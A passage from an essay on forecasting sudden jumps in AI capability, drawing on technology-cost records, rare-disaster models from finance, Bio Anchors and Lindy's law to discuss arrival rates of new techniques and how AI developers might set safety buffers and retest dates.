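Erdil and Sevilla also found that the time between records stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. If people made random attempts of fixed quality at a constant pace, each new record would take about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The pace or quality of attempts must therefore have increased, and records might not keep coming as steadily if effort stopped growing.

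The model has no term for a lasting change in a trend. Only a few of the 25 long speedrunning series showed a trend break, and none clearly showed two. Erdil and Sevilla considered this too little data to test a model of breaks and left the problem to later work. They also tried hidden Markov models, in which a series switches between unobserved states such as slow and fast progress. When properly fitted, these models tended to become deterministic, and their performance depended strongly on the assumed form of progress. If 25 series with at least 50 records each are too few to model breaks, a single AI index with 17 records is very unlikely to be enough.

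The benchmark improvements were shrinking too slowly to suggest a ceiling below 100 percent, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that AI benchmarks were far from saturation. They were right that there was room for improvement, and AI has since made much of that improvement, for example on hard mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. Their estimates come from older benchmarks that mostly tested narrower systems, so a forecaster would need to refit the model before using it on current AI.

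### A jump model tested on 25 technologies

In the marketing paper *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) fitted a jump model to several technologies at once. Their Step And Wait model describes performance as a staircase, in which the height of each step and the wait before it follow gamma distributions. Each technology has its own typical step and wait, drawn from distributions that all the technologies share. The researchers collected data on products such as lamps, batteries, monitors and computer memory, some of it spanning a century or more, then predicted the last five years of each technology's data.

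| Method, without extra market data | Median error in log performance |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change | 0.24 |
| Three S-curves | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

The jump model did best, but only slightly better than predicting no change. Adding data on the number of competing technologies, the year of introduction and similar factors reduced its error to 0.13 but raised its percentage error from 5 to 7 percent. M'Hamdi and Jeong found no benefit from market data in electronics, so the evidence on such indicators is mixed.

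We can learn little from this test about sudden changes of method. Sood and colleagues counted any improvement in the best product as a step, however small. They also gave each technology its own series, so the change from cathode-ray tubes to liquid crystals in monitors starts a new series instead of adding a step to the old one. Their forecasts are single paths built from the expected waits and steps, without probabilities that could be checked for calibration.

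Values fitted to one field can also be far off for another. The average wait was 1.25 years for magnetic storage and almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. Technologies in the same market had similar steps and waits, which would favor estimating AI's values from other kinds of software or computing rather than from lamps.

### Wider intervals without jumps

Farmer and Lafond offer an alternative to all three remedies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They use a very simple model, measure its past errors across many technologies, and make the forecast interval wide enough to cover errors of that size. Jumps widen the interval as any other surprise does, so forecasters don't have to decide which surprises were jumps.

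Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is normal noise. It is a yearly version of Merton's model with the jumps removed. Each surprise permanently shifts the path, so errors accumulate. If the forecaster estimates μ and the noise from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years, divided by the estimated noise variance, is

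(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future noise, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. When the drift is estimated from five past changes, the typical forecast error is about 1.5 times the yearly noise after one year and 7.7 times after ten. The formula contains nothing specific to one technology, so Farmer and Lafond could combine errors from transistors, solar panels and beer.

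Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the data available at a past date. The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. They explained the difference by assuming that part of one year's surprise carries over into the next. When they chose the strength of this carryover to match the errors, the forecast probabilities agreed well with the observed frequencies. Some of that agreement is built in, because they used the same forecasts to set the parameter and to test it. Estimates from the individual series suggested a much weaker carryover, but those series were very short.

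Some of the 53 series contain clear structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these breaks, but their overall forecast errors include the errors the breaks caused. They conclude that breaks weren't large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. They also found little evidence that yearly changes have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Their forecasts still allow for extreme outcomes, because five past changes give only a rough estimate of the size of the noise. The forecast error therefore follows a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. A deviation of more than four standard units in one direction has a probability of 0.8 percent, about 250 times the normal figure. The heavier tails provide some allowance for jumps, even though the model doesn't include them. This allowance shrinks as the series gets longer and the noise estimate improves, whether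 or not jumps have become less likely.

The sample has a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are computer hardware.

Other tests support extrapolating cost trends but show that the forecasts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) reports that researchers have tested two simple laws, in which costs fall with time or with cumulative production, on about 60 technologies, and that both beat several alternatives. In Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a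 2021 comparison of six energy technologies in which both experts and fitted trends tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fall faster also vary more around their trends. On average, the yearly noise is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both in logarithms. Applied to METR's 207-day doubling time, this gives a typical one-year deviation of a factor of about 2.6, or nine months of normal progress. This is a reason to avoid very narrow forecast intervals, but METR's trend is faster than any of the 53 technologies in the study, and it measures time horizons rather than costs.

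The method is also less suitable for short periods. Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, which smooth out sudden changes, so these data can't show whether normally distributed noise underestimates the chance of a large jump within a month. A company planning for 2030 could use this kind of interval, but a developer deciding how long to wait before the next safety test would still need an explicit arrival rate for jumps.

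### Does AI resemble the other cases?

Combining data from many technologies provides more examples of jumps only if AI's jumps come from roughly the same distribution. Farmer and Lafond call it a "bold assumption" that all technologies follow a random process of the same form, and their evidence for it comes from data on costs. In AI Impacts' data, the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, contained 32 large discontinuities, while the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job contained none. A benchmark score could belong to either group, so the estimated frequency of jumps in AI depends heavily on which group is used for comparison.

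A forecaster can use the historical record but discount it. Suppose it contains 10 jumps in 10,000 years of observation, while AI has had one break in eight years. With the gamma formula for arrival rates, the chance of a jump in AI next year is:

- 0.1 percent if each historical year and jump counts fully;
- 1.5 percent if they count for 1 percent of their value;
- 8 percent if they count for 0.1 percent;
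- 16 percent if they don't count at all.

The discount represents how closely AI resembles the other technologies, and one break in AI's trend is far too little data to estimate it. The example also treats a historical jump and a change in the slope of AI progress as the same kind of event, which makes the historical record look more relevant than it is.

Using many AI benchmarks makes the comparison closer, but one technique can affect many of them, so their jumps are not independent. Suppose a forecaster follows 40 benchmarks for five years, and a single technique causes a jump in 30 of them. If the forecaster treats the jumps as independent, 30 jumps in 200 benchmark-years give a rate of 0.10 to 0.21 per benchmark per year, which looks precise. But only one technique arrived in those five years, so the 95 percent interval for the arrival rate of techniques runs from 0.02 to 0.93 a year.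 The 30 results help estimate how much the technique's effect varies between benchmarks. Adding another 40 benchmarks would improve that estimate but would not narrow the interval for the arrival rate.

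## Do the remedies add information?

Each of the three remedies depends on an input that AI data barely constrain, so critics can fairly ask whether the forecast adds anything to the forecaster's assumptions.

### Forecasts that repeat an assumption

The blogger nostalgebraist raised this objection to Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would reach human-level general ability. Cotra used five guesses, most based on biology, for how much computation training such an AI would take. Cotra then estimated how fast developers' *effective compute* (computation multiplied by improvements in algorithms) would grow. The forecast centered on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the objection was that the model was "a wrapper for an assumption" that Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power per dollar, would continue indefinitely.

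Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one was useful because it calculated what followed from them. The arithmetic gives some support to both sides. Alexander puts the required increase at about twelve orders of magnitude. That would take about 22 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, but about 12 years at the 10.7-fold growth later data showed. By contrast, a tenfold error in the computation required would change the 22-year figure by less than two years.

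Most of the error came from one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, mainly because of one study of image classifiers, but the later estimate was 200 percent. When John Crox put updated growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its forecast for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The model's structure held up well, but it couldn't make up for an estimate of algorithmic progress that was far too low.

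Cotra gave readers tools for changing the inputs, but the forecast still put less than a 10 percent chance on dates as early as today's typical estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the forecast treated its main inputs as fixed values instead of distributions that change over time. A jump model with a posterior for the arrival rate addresses Hobbhahn's objection, but it doesn't address nostalgebraist's if the posterior is mostly a guess.

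### Crashes that happened not to occur

Economists have argued since the 1980s about models that depend on rare events. The dispute began with the *equity premium*, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets such as government bills. From 1889 to 1978, American shares returned 6.98 percent a year after inflation and safe assets returned 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 percentage points. In 1985, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott tested a standard model in which investors dislike risk and consumption varies as it did in those years. They showed that it could explain a premium of at most about 0.4 points.

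Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a small chance of an economic crash to a model of share returns. Investors who fear a crash demand a high return on shares, and in a period without one they earn that return without suffering the loss. Rietz wrote that shareholders had been compensated for "the crashes that happened not to occur". In one version, a crash halves output and has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year. With suitable values for investors' patience and dislike of risk, the model then gives an equity premium of 6.14 percentage points and a safe return of 0.74 percent, close to the real figures.

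The result can depend on differences in the crash probability that are too small to detect in a century of data. In another version, a crash cuts output by a quarter. Within Rietz's limits on the other parameters, the largest possible premium is then 0.27 points if the yearly chance of a crash is 0.7 percent, and 6.37 points if it is 0.8 percent.

Many economists thought the crashes Rietz assumed were too large and too frequent. Barro (2006) checked this in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* by counting falls of at least 15 percent in output per person. He found 60 in 35 countries over 100 years, or 1.7 percent per country per year, with an average fall of 29 percent. Barro concluded that disasters of this size and frequency could roughly explain the premium.

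Most of the 60 cases belonged to the First World War, the Great Depression or the Second World War, so they weren't independent. Barro noted that counting these as three global shocks gives a rate of 3 percent a year. The recount changes the uncertainty even more. With the gamma formula and the Jeffreys prior, the 95 percent interval is 1.3 to 2.2 percent a year for 60 events in 3,500 country-years, but 0.8 to 8 percent for three events in 100 years. AI forecasters make the same mistake when they count one technique's effect on many benchmarks as many jumps.

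The evidence didn't settle the dispute. In *Can rare events explain the equity premium puzzle?*, Julliard and Ghosh (2012) answer "Probably not". They find that the recorded disasters are too small to explain the premium unless disasters happen every 6 to 10 years, whereas Barro's rate implies one about every 58 years in a typical country. They add that if the disasters needed to explain the premium were real, the historical data would be unlikely to show the puzzle.

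### Parameters that the data can't check

Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019), in *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*, worked out how to measure a model's dependence on such parameters. They estimate the parameters twice, first from data on the economy alone and then with the added requirement that the model explain share returns. If the second estimate is far more precise, the precision comes mainly from assuming that the model is right. For a single parameter, their measure is

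dark matter = (variance of the first estimate / variance of the second estimate) − 1

With several parameters, this number is the largest value across combinations of them. A value of 74 means economists would need roughly 74 times as much consumption data to reach the same precision without assuming the model.

They applied the measure to four versions of a rare-disaster model. All four match the average premium of 5.09 points in their data and lie on the edge of the 95 percent confidence range estimated from consumption data.

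| Yearly chance of a disaster | Average fall in log consumption | Investors' risk aversion | Dark matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 0.38 | 3 | 17,800 |
| 0.07% | 0.11 | 24 | 560 |
| 3.96% | 0.29 | 3 | 74 |
| 1.81% | 0.07 | 24 | 1.5 |

The versions fit the average premium equally well, but they differ by a factor of about 12,000 in how much they rely on the model being right. Versions with very rare, very large disasters are the hardest to check. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that statistical tests had little power to reject the version that relied most on the model being right when its account of share returns was wrong. That version also tended to fit old data well and new data badly.

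Their remedy is to estimate the disaster parameters from economic data first, hold them fixed, and then fit the share returns. This improved predictions for the version with a value of 17,800 and worsened them for the version with a value of 74. The equivalent for AI is to estimate the arrival rate from a list of past techniques before looking at the forecast it produces, because a rate adjusted until the forecast looks reasonable provides no independent support for that forecast.

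Estimating an arrival rate to within 25 percent takes about 60 events. A forecaster who claims that accuracy after seeing one break in AI's trend is assuming about 60 times as much evidence as the record contains.

Chen and colleagues also studied a model in which the chance of disaster varies over time. The highest dark matter for any single parameter was 262, for the one that sets how long a change in that chance lasts. For the worst combination of parameters, it was 1,490. Changing one assumption at a time can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing dark matter between models with different formulas, because adding parameters can lower it without making the model easier to check.

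### When extreme outcomes dominate

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed another explanation of share returns, which doesn't need a specific disaster. Investors don't know how variable the economy is and have to learn it from limited data. That uncertainty makes the tails of their forecast heavier, and Barro notes that the effect is similar to that of rare disasters. Kenneth Rogoff, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Flaws in the Rietz-Barro Explanation of the Equity Premium*, calls it a variant of the same idea, based on how people form Bayesian assessments of extreme events.

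Suppose that in a jump model, the damage a new technique makes possible is proportional to e^J, where J is the technique's gain in log odds. If J is normally distributed with a known mean of 1.0 and a known standard deviation of 0.5, the expected damage is 3.1 units. If the developer must estimate the mean and standard deviation from two past gains of 0.5 and 1.5, the forecast for J is a Cauchy distribution and the expected damage is infinite.

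More data wouldn't solve this. With any finite number of past gains, the forecast is a Student t distribution, whose tail shrinks as a power of J while the damage grows exponentially, so the expected damage is still infinite. Weitzman later applied this reasoning to climate change and argued that how extreme outcomes are treated can matter more to a decision than anything known about ordinary ones.

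One objection is that real damage has a limit. The forecast from two past gains gives an expected damage of about 390 units if the developer caps damage at 10,000, and about 23,500 if the cap is a million. A cap makes the expected damage finite, but the choice of cap then largely determines the result, and the developer has no data for choosing it. The argument also doesn't determine which action to take. If delaying a model could deprive society of a benefit with an equally heavy tail, the expected loss from delay would be infinite too.

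A developer who needs only the chance of passing a threshold mostly avoids the problem, because a probability can't exceed 1. In the invented example, having to estimate the distribution from two gains changed that chance only slightly. Weitzman's argument matters much more for deciding how much to spend on preventing the worst outcomes.

### How long a test would take

If the inputs can't be checked in advance, a forecaster could hope to judge a jump model by its record. Suppose the true chance of a jump is p each year and a rival forecast gives q. On average, the years needed before the record is 20 times as probable under the true forecast as under the rival are

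years = ln 20 / [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

If p is 25 percent and q is 5 percent, distinguishing them takes about 13 years. If q is 15 percent instead, it takes about 89 years. Recording the exact dates of jumps, rather than whether each year had one, shortens these times only to about 12 and 77 years. By the same standard, it would take more than 40,000 years to distinguish Rietz's crash probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 percent.

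Luck can make the test longer or misleading. Even if the true chance of a jump is 25 percent a year, there is a 13 percent chance of at most one jump in 13 years, and that record would still favor the 5 percent forecast. But a very low forecast can fail quickly, because jumps in two successive years are 25 times as probable under the 25 percent forecast as under the 5 percent one. It takes about 13 years without a jump to produce similarly strong evidence for the 5 percent forecast.

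AI forecasters have hardly begun to collect such records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also notes that some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, far sooner than the 13 years needed for even the easier comparison.

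### Can anyone forecast a paradigm shift?

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider it "near impossible" to predict what true paradigm shifts in AI will be and what effects they will have, but they warn against ignoring them. Leaving breaks out because they are hard to predict would still be a forecast, since it would give a new technique a probability of almost zero. Lee and colleagues also left breaks out, but for other reasons.

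Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "paradigm shift" for dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. They classify longer reasoning at the time of use, better memory and continual learning as evolutions of the current paradigm, and they think research on these is easier to follow. By this definition, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 wasn't a paradigm shift, though it is the clearest break in AI's capability trends. A developer who needs a safety buffer has to allow for both kinds of change. Forecasters can also estimate how often new techniques arrive without knowing what the next one will be, as insurers do with house fires, although insurers have far more cases.

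*From AGI to ASI* makes two other points that affect the choice of model more directly. First, most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, so drift and ordinary noise may describe much of the progress. Second, paradigm shifts are likely to come when researchers reach the limits of the current approach. The arrival rate would then be low while scores rise and higher once they flatten. A constant rate would therefore be too low for the developer in the invented example, whose scores have just reached a plateau.

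### Counting past breakthroughs twice

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes a similar argument but draws a different conclusion. Scott Alexander expects AI companies to avoid risky new approaches as long as their existing one keeps improving. If that approach stops improving, he expects them to try the alternatives already available, and progress to continue from the same point at the same rate. The best forecast would then be the existing trend. Its slope already includes the effect of past breakthroughs, so adding jumps would count breakthroughs twice.

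The objection is correct about a carelessly built model. In the earlier jump model, the drift is 0.2 a year in log odds, and jumps averaging 1.0 arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year, so a long record would show growth of about 0.5 a year. A forecaster who used 0.5 as the drift and then added the jumps would count them twice, raising expected growth to 0.8 a year. The chance that an AI model now at 39 percent passes 60 percent within three years would rise from 59 percent to almost 100 percent.

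Merton's formula corrects the double count by subtracting the jumps' average contribution from the drift. The jumps still change the chance of a sudden gain. The chance of passing 60 percent within six months is practically zero with steady growth of 0.5 a year and no jumps, but just under 10 percent with a drift of 0.2 and jumps.

The correction also depends on which breakthroughs the record contains. The developer's six scores include no jumps, so there is nothing to subtract. For longer records, the dates and the scale both matter. Astral Codex Ten describes two changes of trend in AI so far, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Cotra's forecast already included the first. The second made the trend steeper, but in a quantity that Cotra wasn't measuring.

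### Lindy's law

Alexander's default for a forecaster who knows nothing about the process is Lindy's law: a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If it has lasted a years, then

P(it changes within the next t years) = t/(a + t)

Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend changes within two more years is therefore 2/9, or 22 percent. Under this formula, the median wait is seven more years and the average wait is infinite.

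The reasoning assumes that the forecaster encounters the trend at a random time. For example, someone who happens to pass a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is unlikely to have come in the final hour before the next eruption. But people tend to ask whether an AI trend is about to change when something has made them suspect it will, so the timing of the question isn't random.

This formula also depends on more than ignorance. It follows from a uniform prior on the rate of change, and Littlewood and Strigini used it for software that hasn't failed. The Jeffreys prior is also meant to represent ignorance, but it lowers the chance of a change within two years from 22 to 12 percent and raises the median wait from 7 to 21 years. Alexander admits to not knowing what the assumed distribution would mean for AI.

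The choice of starting point has an even larger effect. The table uses the 2019 date and four landmarks that Alexander lists.

| Start of the period | Years so far | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer neural networks, 1967 | 59 | 3% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| Transformers, the design behind language models, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
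| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% |

Alexander uses this variation deliberately, matching the starting point to the size of the change. An advance as important as the transformer has a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years, and one as important as deep learning has the same chance of arriving within about five years. These estimates are a useful reply to people who think human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander also expects the real waits to be shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers is growing.

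Lindy's law is less helpful for setting a safety margin. It uses only the time since the last landmark, not the intervals between earlier ones. Alexander's list has three landmarks after 2010: transformers in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. With the gamma formula and the Jeffreys prior, three events in 16 years give a 34 percent chance of another within two years. Lindy's law also doesn't predict the size of the change or whether progress will speed up or stop.

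### Setting margins and retest dates

A jump model does separate the rate of jumps from their size, so the developer can see which matters more. The next table starts from the invented example, in which jumps arrive at a rate of 0.35 a year and add an average of 1.0 in log odds. These values give about a 10 percent chance of passing 60 percent within six months. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Chance of passing 60% within six months |
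|---|---|
| Arrival rate from 0.08 to 0.80 a year | 3% to 22% |
| Average jump from 0.5 to 1.5 | 4% to 15% |
| Exponential instead of normal jump sizes | 7% |
| Drift from 0 to 0.4 a year | 10% to 12% |

The developer would learn most from better evidence on the arrival rate and least from a more precise drift, even though repeated tests of the old method measure drift best. The calculation shows where more evidence would be useful, but it hasn't produced new evidence about techniques. The developer should also vary the rate and the jump size together, given what Chen and colleagues found about combinations.

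A wide range can still settle a decision. If the developer's rule is to add safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 1 percent, every rate in the interval calls for safeguards. If the threshold is 10 percent, some rates call for safeguards and others don't, and the average forecast is itself about 10 percent. The interval comes from an assumed record of three breakthroughs in ten years. If the record were instead the single clear break in AI's trend since early 2019, the chance would range from 0.4 to 17 percent, which wouldn't settle the decision even under the 1 percent rule.

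A developer can also use the jump model to set a retest date. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 5 percent chance that the AI model passes 60 percent before the next test. At 0.35 jumps a year, the developer has to retest within about three months. The limit is about a year at the bottom of the interval for the jump rate and five or six weeks at the top. Each retest has to include the newest techniques, because repeating the old method would miss the jump.

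To set a safety buffer, the developer reverses the calculation to find how low the score must be today. Suppose the chance of passing the 50 percent danger threshold within six months must stay below 5 percent. Ignoring drift and noise, the model can score at most 21 percent today if jumps arrive at the average rate, and at most 14 percent if they arrive at the highest rate in the interval. At the lowest rate, the chance of any jump in that time is only 4 percent, so the developer would need no buffer. A developer who chooses 21 percent is making a judgment about the arrival rate, but other people can see and dispute it.

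Sarma and colleagues recommend an approach that depends less on the rate. They advise decision-makers to agree in advance on observable events that will make them reassess their plans, and to build monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. For example, a developer could retest whenever a new technique raises any public model's log odds by 0.5, and by the calculated date at the latest. This works if the technique becomes public before someone applies it to the developer's model.

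Google could use such calculations to set the safety buffer in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework gives no arrival rate or expected gain for later elicitation techniques, so the published buffer rests on the company's judgment. If Google stated even rough estimates of both, someone who expected techniques to arrive twice as often could work out how much larger the buffer should be.
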